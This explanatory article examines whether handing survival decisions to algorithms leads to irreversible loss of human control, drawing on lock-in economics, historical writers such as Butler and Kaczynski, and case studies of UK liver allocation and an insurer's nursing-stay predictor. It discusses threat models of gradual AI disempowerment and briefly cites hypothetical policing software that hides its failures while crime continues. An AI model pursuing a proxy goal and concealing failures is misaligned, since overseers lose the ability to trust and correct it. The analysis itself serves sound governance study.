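# Delegating survival decisions to algorithms: lock-in, AI and human control over the future of society

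## What the claim says and where it came from

A survival decision is one on which people's lives or a society's continued existence depend. Examples include who gets the last intensive care bed, which district loses power in a shortage, and whether to launch a missile in response to a radar signal. Delegating such a decision means handing it to an algorithm. Some writers argue that societies are delegating more and more of their survival decisions, one convenient step at a time, and are heading for a point where nobody can take those decisions back. A New Zealand newspaper printed a version of this argument in 1863, before computers existed, and researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) still put forward new ones.

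The argument combines three claims that need different evidence, though writers usually present them as one story. The drift claim is that societies are already drifting into dependence. The acceleration claim is that AI speeds this up. Writers disagree about the steering claim, with some holding that people can still shape where the drift leads and others that they cannot.

### How the claims come apart

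The drift claim is about the present, so testing it means finding out who makes survival decisions today and whether those people could manage without the software. The claim could be true even in a world without AI. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber, held a similar view. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto, which contains the best-known statement of the whole argument. In it, he first imagined machines that do everything better than people. He then supposed that computer scientists never manage to build them, and still expected workers to become more specialised and more docile, "like cells of a giant organism". In his view, the industrial system takes away people's control over their lives with or without AI.

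Anyone who makes the acceleration claim needs to compare the rate of drift before AI with the rate since. The claim can also hold as a forecast, even if no drift has happened yet. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, write that human attempts to shape the world are currently the only goal-directed process influencing the future. They worry that people could lose control of important decisions if AI becomes capable enough to make automating most of the economy both possible and desirable, and if people do not understand the systems well enough to be sure that they pursue what their operators want. A reader can accept all of that and still deny that people have lost any control so far. A society could also be drifting at a pace that AI does not change, for example because budgets and procurement rules set the speed rather than the quality of the software.

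Writers who share the alarm disagree about whether people can steer the process, and the word "inevitable" causes much of the confusion. Kaczynski denied that the process was inevitable and called for a revolution to stop it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, held that self-replicating technologies such as nanobots were inevitable, but he also asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. That request makes sense only if people can influence how a technology turns out even when they can't prevent it. Whether people can steer is therefore at least two questions, whether a technology arrives and what people do with it once it has.

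### Degrees of delegation

A hospital with ten intensive care beds and fourteen patients who need one could hand the decision to software in three stages. At first the software only gives advice, printing a risk score beside each patient's name, and a doctor decides who gets a bed. A year later the software draws up the allocation itself as a default, which takes effect after fifteen minutes unless the doctor changes it. Later still the software assigns beds without review, and a porter is already moving the patient when the doctor hears about it.

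Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction for AI systems in general. Some systems answer a question and stop, while others pick their own intermediate steps, act, check the result and continue without approval at every stage. The paper also separates how much freedom people give a system from how reliably the system uses it, since the hospital could give the most freedom to an unreliable program.

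The degree of delegation also doesn't determine who is in control. Suppose that at the default stage, hospital policy still holds the doctor responsible, but she has fifteen minutes for fourteen patients, sees a ranking without reasons, and must justify each change in writing. She has formal authority but very little effective influence. Psychologists would also expect some automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Now suppose that at a second hospital the software acts without review, but a committee of clinicians sets the criteria, reads the file on every death, has rewritten the weights, and runs the ward without the software one weekend a month. Although the second hospital has delegated more, it has kept far more control.

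Sienicki and Sienicki would agree about the second hospital. Meaningful agency, as they use the term, requires a practical ability to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but it does not require people to supervise every action. They also warn that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

Reversibility is people's practical ability to take back a delegated decision without more expense or disruption than they can bear. A contract may let a hospital drop its patient-ranking software at thirty days' notice, but the hospital may still be unable to do without it if nobody on the staff has ranked patients by hand for six years.

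### Dependence and permanent loss

The strong version of the argument requires permanent human disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as a state in which humanity has permanently lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. Extensive delegation does not meet this definition, and neither does a temporary loss of control. A hospital that cannot allocate beds for a day because a server has failed depends on its software, but it has not lost anything for good. People in a state of permanent disempowerment might still be numerous and rich.

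They describe one gradual route to it:

1. People transfer consequential authority to AI systems.
2. Meaningful human agency erodes.
3. Realistic ways of restoring it disappear.
4. The loss is then permanent.

Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for the transfer of authority is not evidence for the disappearance of the remedy. To keep the questions apart they use two quantities. One, *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time. The other, *Q*, is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way:

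*Q* = P(no permanent loss of agency | hazardous process)

In an invented example, *H* is 0.3 and *Q* is 0.95, so people in that society have little control now but will very probably regain it. The paper gives no calibrated scale for *H*, so the symbols do not measure anything yet. Using two separate symbols still makes it clear that people can have little control now without losing it forever.

The part of the claim that needs the most proof is that the loss would be permanent. If a single hospital automates and its doctors lose their skills, the loss is unlikely to be permanent, because the hospital can hire doctors from the next town. A whole society couldn't do this if every hospital automated in the same decade, but it would still have textbooks, medical schools and time to train new doctors. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain why retraining a generation of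 doctors would be impossible, or why no one with the power to order it ever would.

Sienicki and Sienicki also leave open how influence is spread among people, which is a large gap. They don't say whether humanity is in control if forty people direct all the machines and eight billion direct none. Kaczynski considered that case and thought that if humans kept control of large machine systems, a tiny elite would hold that control and would no longer need anyone else's work. It would matter little to most people whether a program or its owner made decisions about them.

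### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Path dependence is the way earlier events and choices shape or narrow later ones. A standard example is the economist W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which early luck can determine the winner. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence. In *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability.

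Suppose the feature is who allocates scarce medical care in some country, and a well-informed observer gives doctors, elected boards, insurers and unreviewed software a 25% chance each of filling that role in the long run. Parliament then passes a law on hospital purchasing, and the observer raises the software's chance to 90%. The feature locked in when the law passed, even if the software will not run any wards for another ten years. The definition applies to one feature at a time, so everything else about the country may stay in turmoil. The words "notable" and "much less" make the definition imprecise about borderline cases.

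In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. He rejects the more intuitive definition of lock-in as a state society cannot escape, because it would exclude some of the most important cases. For example, a ruling group might keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely. Its members could change course at any time but never will. Under that definition, this society would not be locked in, however certain its future. He also thinks it is too simple to define lock-in as a state that persists with high probability. A loose standard of persistence would include cases that do not belong, while a strict one would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

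MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, and he sets three conditions for it:

- The effect could easily have failed to occur, if history had gone another way.
- It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, assuming that civilisation lasts a long time.
- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

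He wrote them to answer a sceptic who thinks that, extinction aside, the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. They are also a demanding test for the delegation argument. The hospital's software may well pass the first condition, since another vendor or minister would have led to a different outcome. It almost certainly fails the second, because hospitals replace their software after years or decades. So the argument needs a further mechanism that makes an ordinary purchase have lasting effects, and one of MacAskill's candidates is an institution whose rules an AGI enforces.

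MacAskill's definition and the one from Sienicki and Sienicki can lead to different conclusions about the same society. A government might be able to withdraw its algorithms from hospitals and power grids within five years, and have the staff to do it, but never do so because keeping them is more comfortable and costs less. Dependence on the algorithms may then be locked in under MacAskill's definition, but people would not be permanently disempowered under the other, because a realistic way back exists. Much of the dispute over whether people "can" change course is about which of these conclusions matters.

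Lock-in need not be bad, either. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the United States Constitution may have fixed some liberal values for an extremely long time. A lasting rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch would likewise lock in human control.

### The idea before 2010

In June 1863, Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He expected people to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and to be better off for it. People and machines would depend on each other, since machines needed people to build, feed and repair them. Butler called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. He argued that if people objected that this was impossible, the harm was already done and their servitude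 had begun.

It is hard to say how much of this Butler meant, since he ended by offering the subject to the local Philosophical Society and later used the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon*. But his reply to the objector is a test of reversibility, perhaps the first applied to technology as a whole. It is a bad test, because people who cannot destroy all machines at once may still be able to do without any particular one, or to change what it does.

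In the twentieth century the worry split into two, one about dependence on machines and the other about the machines' purposes. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, wrote in the second tradition. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a passage that credits Wiener, Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky with noting that people can make good use of highly intelligent machines only if the machines' objectives match their own. This problem differs from dependence because a society might rely completely on machines whose objectives are exactly right.

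Social critics stayed closer to Butler. In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski names the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American historian Lewis Mumford as writers who had already discussed what technological progress does to human dignity. By 1977, the idea of technology out of control was established enough for Langdon Winner to study it in *Autonomous Technology* as a theme in the history of political thought.

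Later writers quote Kaczynski's own passage, in which he supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. He expects control to drift to the machines, without humanity deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. As society's problems grow more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions, simply because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and turning the machines off, he wrote, "would amount to suicide".

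Kaczynski's story has force because no one in it makes a mistake. The machines decide well, and people lose control for that reason. Whittlestone and Clarke instead fear systems that pursue the wrong goal, such as policing software that reduces complaints and hides its failures while crime continues. A critic can fairly ask what is wrong with losing control to machines that decide well, and the same question applies to Butler's contented domestic animals. The answer depends on whether control over one's future has value apart from good results, which no evidence about algorithms will settle.

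The last step of the passage is weaker than the rest. Kaczynski shows at most that turning the machines off suddenly would be fatal, and he gives no argument that people couldn't phase them out slowly. Turning off a country's electricity tonight would kill many people, but countries routinely close power stations one by one after building something else. He also treats making decisions and setting their aims as a single ability, though people who could never compute an allocation of hospital beds or electricity may still be able to say whom it should favour.

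Two technologists made the passage famous. Kurzweil reprinted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which named Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read it in a preprint of the book in 1998 and was shaken. Joy (2000) quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* article. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

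When Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski thought people would lose control in much the same way. Joy found a harsher mechanism in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to price humans out of the necessities of life. Moravec acknowledged that governments could delay this with taxes, perhaps for a long time.

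Joy's own proposal addressed a different danger from drift. He was most frightened by self-replication in robots, engineered organisms and nanobots, and he wanted researchers to give up work on the most dangerous technologies altogether. Kurzweil's case for guidelines and oversight was a reply to this call for relinquishment.

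## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

A hospital's choice of software can matter in the long run only if something makes it hard to undo. Economists have closely studied one such mechanism, increasing returns, in which an option becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. A small event, such as a dog running into the road, could decide which side wins, because once one side gets far enough ahead, it becomes the safer one and eventually everyone drives on it.

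Economists already knew that increasing returns allow several final outcomes, but they couldn't explain how one of them came about. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) addressed this by following the adopters one by one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published the final version.

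### Arthur's model step by step

Many people own an outdated machine, and two new technologies, A and B, could replace it. Each owner waits until the old machine fails, then must choose A or B permanently. Half the owners are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. Owners can see how many people have already chosen each technology, and they pick the one that benefits them more at that moment. Later adoptions do not change the benefit an earlier adopter receives.

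Arthur wrote the payoffs in letters. With invented numbers they might look like this:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 × (users of A) | 8 + 0.1 × (users of B) |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 × (users of A) | 10 + 0.1 × (users of B) |

The first few adopters follow their own taste, because 2 points of natural preference outweigh a handful of other users. A type S adopter gives up on B when

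8 + 0.1 × (users of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (users of B),

which happens once A leads by more than 20 users. At a lead of exactly 20 the two pay the same, and suppose that she then follows her own taste. At 21 she picks A. Type R adopters wanted A anyway, so from here on everybody picks A, the lead only grows, and the market has locked in. If B gets 21 ahead, the same thing happens in reverse.

Lock-in depends only on the size of the lead, not on the total number of users. Until the market locks in, each type R arrival raises A's lead by one and each type S arrival lowers it by one. Since the two types arrive in random order, the lead changes like a gambler's winnings in a game where two players start with £21 each and bet £1 on each coin toss until one is broke. *Gambler's ruin*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Leeds, gives the average length of a fair game as one player's starting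 money multiplied by the other's. Here that is 21 × 21 tosses, so on average 441 people choose before the market locks in.

Under increasing returns, an observer who knew every payoff, but not the order in which the old machines would fail, could be certain that one technology would take the whole market but could not predict which one. Luck does not decide the winner under other kinds of returns. If payoffs did not depend on the number of users, type R would always choose A, type S would always choose B, and each technology would end up with about half the market. Under diminishing returns, the leader becomes less attractive as it spreads, which also keeps the market shared. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

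In the same example, a government's ability to influence the result depends heavily on when it acts. Suppose it pays 1 point to everyone who picks B, starting with the first adopter. Type S then chooses A only when A leads by more than 30, while type R chooses B as soon as B leads by more than 10. B's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%. If the government instead starts paying when A already leads by 60, the payment changes nothing, because even type S gets 4 points more from A without it. Getting type S to choose B would take a payment of more than 4 points, and getting type R to do so as well would take more than 8. Both amounts rise by 0.1 with every new adopter.

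Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite among competing technologies should steer adoption towards it at the outset. He also recognised that this is difficult, because it is hard to tell early on what a technology will eventually be worth, and exploring many of them is expensive.

### The dispute over the evidence

In the worked example neither technology is better overall, so it does no harm if one wins by luck. Arthur's more alarming claim was that a market can lock in to the worse technology even when everyone chooses sensibly. The usual evidence is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, an American typewriter inventor, arranged the letters in 1873 so that the type bars would jam less often. The Remington factory made about a thousand machines with his layout, employers bought them, teachers taught the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak's layout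 of 1932 was reportedly 35% faster, but hardly anyone switched to it.

The economic historian Paul David made the story of the QWERTY keyboard famous. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that typists' skills and their machines had to match, that QWERTY became cheaper to support as it spread, and that retraining was costly. David held that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. He also repeated a claim that a typist who switched to the Dvorak layout would earn back the cost within ten days. Readers should have doubted this claim, because an employer with forty typists owns the machines and pays the wages, so it could have retrained all forty and kept the gain without waiting for anyone else.

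Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Much of the case for Dvorak had rested on a wartime US Navy study that Dvorak himself oversaw while holding the patent. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page that explains the layout's advantages, describes the Navy experiments as biased at best. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and found that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Although QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets choose badly, it is still good evidence that a choice can outlast the reasons for it, since people still use the layout on machines that have no type bars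 to jam.

The history of home video supports Arthur even less. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis describe how Sony's Betamax lost its early lead to VHS, which could record for longer. Sony put its Betamax recorder on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The electronics company RCA brought VHS to American shops in the summer of 1977. VHS used a bigger cassette that held more tape, so RCA's machine could record for four hours, enough for a whole football game, while Sony's could record for two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. This account contradicts the common view, repeated in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, that VHS beat a superior format.

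Liebowitz and Margolis think that the word "path dependence" hides three different claims, which they call degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A person who once parted his hair on the left may do so for life.
- In the second degree, people later regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time.
- In the third degree, the choice was an avoidable error. A better option was known and feasible, then or later, and people still failed to take it.

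The first two degrees of path dependence are common and consistent with standard economics. Only the third implies that a market has failed. Liebowitz and Margolis accuse writers on path dependence of collecting examples of the first two and then drawing conclusions that only the third would support.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that the third degree can last, and they use one of Arthur's own tables to argue this. In the table, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster, so B is better once it has enough users. Short-sighted adopters all pick A. But if everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, and everyone knows the table and expects a large market, they can all pick B from the start. An owner can also steer adopters to the better option. Suppose A and B are towns where firms gain from having neighbours. The owner of town B's land can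 subsidise the first firms and recover the money from later ones. If 100 firms are coming, they calculate that town B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these subsidies, against 1,450 for town A's owner. A patent could give the owner of a technology the same incentive.

The argument from ownership is stronger than the argument from foresight. Foresight is not enough to prevent lock-in, because even someone who knows that B would be better for everybody has good reason to pick A if they expect the others to pick it. Arthur similarly argued that guesses about which technology will win can be self-fulfilling even when they have little basis. An owner can break this deadlock by paying the first adopters, but this requires that someone own the better technology and be able to collect from those who benefit later.

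Those conditions often fail outside markets. For example, no one owns the practice of letting doctors allocate beds, so no one can subsidise it now and charge for it later. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical evidence that private markets lock in inferior outcomes, but added that less is known about nonmarket settings. Many of the bodies that make survival decisions operate in such settings, including public hospitals, courts and armies.

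In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David blamed economists' resistance to the idea of path dependence on "sunk cost hysteresis", meaning that they had invested too much in their old way of thinking to give it up.

The dispute about efficiency is only partly relevant to the argument about delegation, because even a first-degree case could be serious. Every hospital might choose its software wisely and get good value from it, and the country might still be unable to afford to take back the decisions it had delegated. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that outcome efficient if switching cost more than it was worth. But that judgment depends on whether anyone has put a value on being able to switch, and the patients who would benefit from that ability do not sign the contract.

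### How decision systems collect users and ties

Several things can tie a hospital to its bed-allocation software, and not all of them involve increasing returns. Money already spent is the weakest. A hospital that paid £5 million for the program can't get that money back, so the expense is no reason to stay. But the hospital now owns the program, and Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm will sensibly keep inferior equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running the replacement. If the old program costs £1 million a year to run, and a better one costs £700,000 a year to run plus £600,000 a year to pay for the purchase, the hospital keeps the old program, even if no other hospital has ever used that program.

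How much training a hospital must provide depends partly on which program other hospitals use. When most hospitals in a region run the same program, nursing schools teach it, and a hospital that runs a different one has to retrain every recruit. Data formats have a similar effect. If forty hospitals record patients' conditions in the fields that one vendor's program requires, a forty-first can exchange records with all of them by buying that program. The same was true of railways and track gauge, the distance between the rails. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

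David later extended his argument from machines to organisations. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), he compared an organisation's communication channels and codes to long-lived equipment. A ward's forms, abbreviations and reporting lines take years to build up, and they work because everyone knows them. If staff reorganise them around a ranking that a program produces each morning, removing the program also means rebuilding the ward's habits. David also argued that shared history helps people form matching expectations, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. For example, a night nurse who expects the day team to follow the ranking will prepare for that.

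Legal rules can also make the choice harder to reverse. If a court accepts a doctor's departure from the software's ranking as evidence of negligence, doctors will depart from it less often, even if they have a formal right to override it. A hospital that drops the software may have to explain the decision to its insurer. Other systems may also come to depend on the ranking. An ambulance service might use it to decide where to send patients, and a health ministry might use it to calculate payments. If the hospital then replaced its software, the ambulance service and the ministry would have to change theirs too, though they may gain nothing from doing so.

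These arguments give reasons to expect lock-in, but they don't measure it. Arthur left open whether his results applied to any part of the real economy. He also noted that the gains from wider adoption may level off, in which case two technologies can share a market indefinitely. If a hospital gains a lot from having forty others on the same program but almost nothing more from having four hundred, a country could keep several programs going, each a working alternative to the others.

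### Carbon lock-in and technological momentum

Energy is the best-studied case of machines and institutions making each other hard to change. Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 1999 to explain why industrial economies were slow to adopt low-carbon technologies that already existed and often seemed to pay for themselves. He argued that power stations, grids, cars and roads had grown into systems that depended on one another. Governments began to regulate these systems for safety and to guarantee supply, which gave them official standing. Firms and agencies whose work depended on the systems had reasons to defend them, and people moved to suburbs they could reach only by car. A cheaper solar panel therefore has to compete with the existing technology and with the institutions and living patterns that developed around it.

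Decision software could follow a similar route. A hospital buys a program, a regulator certifies it, a ministry writes it into its payment rules, and a profession grows up to maintain it. The later steps probably matter more for software than for energy. A power station can run for decades, and its owners want to recover what they paid for it, whereas a hospital can delete a program in an afternoon. If decision software locks in for the long term, it will mostly be because of the institutions around it. That makes it easier to reverse in one respect, since a parliament can repeal a payment rule faster than a country can rebuild its power stations, though only if someone in parliament wants to repeal it.

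The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how this balance shifts over time. He thought two older views, that technology shapes society and that society shapes technology, were both right, but at different stages. While a technology is young, people can deliberately control what it is for and how widely it spreads. As it matures, it becomes tied to the organisations, skills and habits around it, and then it shapes society more than society shapes it. A common example of technology shaping society is the difference between the compact old cities of the American East Coast and the later ones that planners built around the car.

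Hughes's theory and Arthur's subsidy calculation both favor acting early, but for different reasons. In Arthur's calculation, the subsidy needed to change course grows as the leading technology gains users. In Hughes's theory, change becomes harder as more of society depends on the system, and that dependence can keep growing after the last user has joined. But people can sometimes overcome this momentum. US utilities had been running nuclear reactors for about two decades when public opposition grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The opposition helped stop them from building new reactors, though they kept most of the ones they had. Refusing a new installation is usually much easier than removing an existing one, so a country that is uneasy about decision software could start by refusing new installations.

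### What the model leaves out

Adopters in Arthur's model choose only once, whereas hospitals can leave each time their contracts come up for renewal. Arthur discussed subsidies only for people who had yet to choose, so the model cannot represent a ministry that pays existing users to switch. In the worked example, a payment of a few points per user would be enough to get many of them to switch. The model does not cover whether a government would find the money, which is a political question.

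The adopters in the model also cannot act together. Each person arrives alone, and when A is far ahead, nobody gains by being the only one to choose B. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online notebook on the subject, explains that sticking with the old technology can be a Nash equilibrium, in which no one does better by changing alone, even though everybody would do better if all of them changed. An authority that can move everyone on the same day solves this problem. Sweden did this with Arthur's own example in September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The switch took years of preparation, but no driver had to go first. Governments have also abandoned algorithms that they had already put to use.

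Arthur's model also leaves out any later rival with a payoff high enough to cancel the leader's advantage, because both of its technologies are available from the start and follow fixed payoff rules. VHS was roughly such a rival to Betamax. In a field that changes as fast as AI, new rivals may appear so often that no single vendor's program stays in place for long. Delegation could still persist, because a hospital could change its program every three years and never return the decision to its doctors. Organisations do sometimes break out of self-reinforcing habits, and Sydow (2009) treats such breakouts as part of the same theory that explains how organisations get stuck.

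A hospital that can change vendors may still be locked in to a standard. But it can be locked in without losing control over its decisions, a distinction that much of the discussion of lock-in misses. Everyone in a country has to drive on the same side of the road, for example, but drivers still decide where to go. Similarly, a hospital may be unable to leave a particular record format for thirty years while its doctors allocate every bed themselves.

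The model applies to human control only if its options are changed to software that decides (A) and doctors who decide (B). Doctors are then the incumbents. Medical schools, professional bodies, case law and patients' habits all support them and make the next hospital more likely to rely on doctors too. By Arthur's reasoning, this lead should protect human decision-making from software. The model can explain why a country might struggle to return to doctors once most of its hospitals had delegated the decision, but not why the first hospitals would delegate it.

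## Which life-and-death decisions are already left to algorithms

Hospitals, insurers, armies and electricity companies all use algorithms in decisions that can kill people. That alone doesn't prove that human control is shrinking, because people may never have controlled those decisions. Prices have long determined who can get a medicine. Officials used points tables to decide whom to treat or house long before anyone put the tables on a computer, and a clerk who applied one in 1960 had about as much say as a clerk who reads a score off a screen today. To show a decline, one has to compare today's software with the control people actually had at the time, without assuming that doctors were once free to weigh every case.

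*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes where increasing delegation to AI would end. AI would make high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and no person would take part in them or be able to oversee them effectively. The paper presents this as a sketch of how harm could occur and makes no claim about how likely it is. The description is useful for assessing systems because a system can meet some parts of it without meeting others.

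### Donor livers in the United Kingdom

The British scheme for offering donor livers has the best public records of any case. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scheme changed on 20 March 2018. Before then, most livers went to a transplant centre, which chose the patient. Since then, if the donor died by brain death, a score usually determines which patient is offered the liver. People who will not live long without a transplant still come first, in order of waiting time, and so do a few small groups. If the donor died because the heart stopped, the centre still chooses the patient.

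The program uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* From these it estimates how long each patient would live with this liver and without any transplant, counting only the next five years:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm scores patients, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer of a liver. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned that doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal, according to a 2023 Financial Times investigation retold by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

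Hospitals can veto an offer, though, and they often do. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers 9,915 offers to named patients between March 2018 and September 2025, about a tenth of them to patients on a separate list. Hospitals declined 54% of the offers and accepted another 20% without using the liver for that patient. The remaining 26% led to a transplant. Many of the livers were presumably in poor condition, but hospitals also declined 47% of the offers of livers that surgeons later transplanted into someone.

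Being able to decline a liver gives doctors less control than choosing who receives it. A hospital that declines a liver for one patient can't choose another of its own patients to receive it, because the offer moves to the next name on the list. Centres choose the recipient only if nobody accepts the liver at any earlier stage. This happened with 2,006 livers, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them.

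For patients with chronic liver disease, the share of offers declined fell from 55% in the scheme's first year to 45% in the latest year. Doctors may have become more willing to accept any match the score produces (automation bias), or the matches may have improved. Hospitals may also have become able to use livers they once refused. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

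### The five-year limit

The five-year limit can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a man of 62 would live 0.7 years without a transplant and a woman of 30 would live 2.4 years. With a new liver, each can expect to live 4.4 of the next five years. He scores 3.7 and she scores 2.0, so he gets the liver. She might live another forty years with it and he another fifteen, but the score doesn't count any years after the fifth.

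Narayanan and colleagues report that a patient group warned officials about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because longer records were not readily available. About 85% of recipients survive that long, so expected survival with a transplant over that period is around 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score therefore ranks people mainly by how soon they would die without a transplant.

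There is disagreement over how badly younger patients do. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and 285 more by other routes. Those figures refute Trivedi's claim, but they don't show that younger patients have an equal chance. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures showing that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes research in which some older patients who were too well to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients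 with severe disease.

Whether this is an error depends on the scheme's purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit suits the second aim but works against the first.

Two other faults were plainly mistakes. The model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so for three years the score rarely gave cancer patients a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the model in October 2022. Named offers to these patients rose from 67 in 2021/22 to 111 in the first year after the revision, then fell to 59 in the most recent year, when hospitals received fewer named offers overall. The other fault occurred in September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced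 an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change altered how many patients the program put forward by name.

### Whether doctors lost control

The scheme seems to have helped. According to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, while survival after transplant stayed about the same. Longer-term results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that part of any gain came from sharing livers nationally, which the UK began at the same time.

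Before 2018, doctors already ranked patients partly by a severity score based on a few blood tests, and most other countries used something similar. MIT dates the first computer-based organ matching system to 1977. But the transplant centre still chose the patient, so the new scheme did take a decision away from doctors. Narayanan and colleagues add that doctors had made these choices without much formal reasoning or accountability. Patients may therefore have lost little control, and they gained a published rule they could challenge.

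Since then, doctors have regained some of these decisions because the mix of donors has changed. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, and these livers rose from 20% of those transplanted in the UK in 2018/19 to 38% in 2024/25. The score determined the recipient in 425 transplants in the scheme's first year and in 279 in the twelve months to early October 2024.

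Doctors have also taken back the whole decision once, because of Covid-19. Between 27 March and 9 July 2020, centres could give a liver to any clinically urgent patient, and surgeons carried out 140 planned adult transplants. They were still in practice because they had continued to choose recipients for livers outside the scheme. In *Your voice matters* (2025), the British Liver Trust invited patients to take part in a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. PSC Support and the groups that joined its response asked for a better algorithm.

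### Nursing care for insured Americans

Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage, a form of public health insurance that private companies run. After a hospital stay, the insurer decides how long it will pay for a nursing home. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would stay there. The program compares the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients.

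UnitedHealth says its staff use the program's estimate only as a guide and decide coverage by Medicare's criteria. But the medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate. If that is right, employees risked their jobs by overriding the estimate, which in practice worked as a default.

Families of former policyholders sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let them pursue the claim that the company had broken its contracts, which promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether staff or an algorithm had made those decisions.

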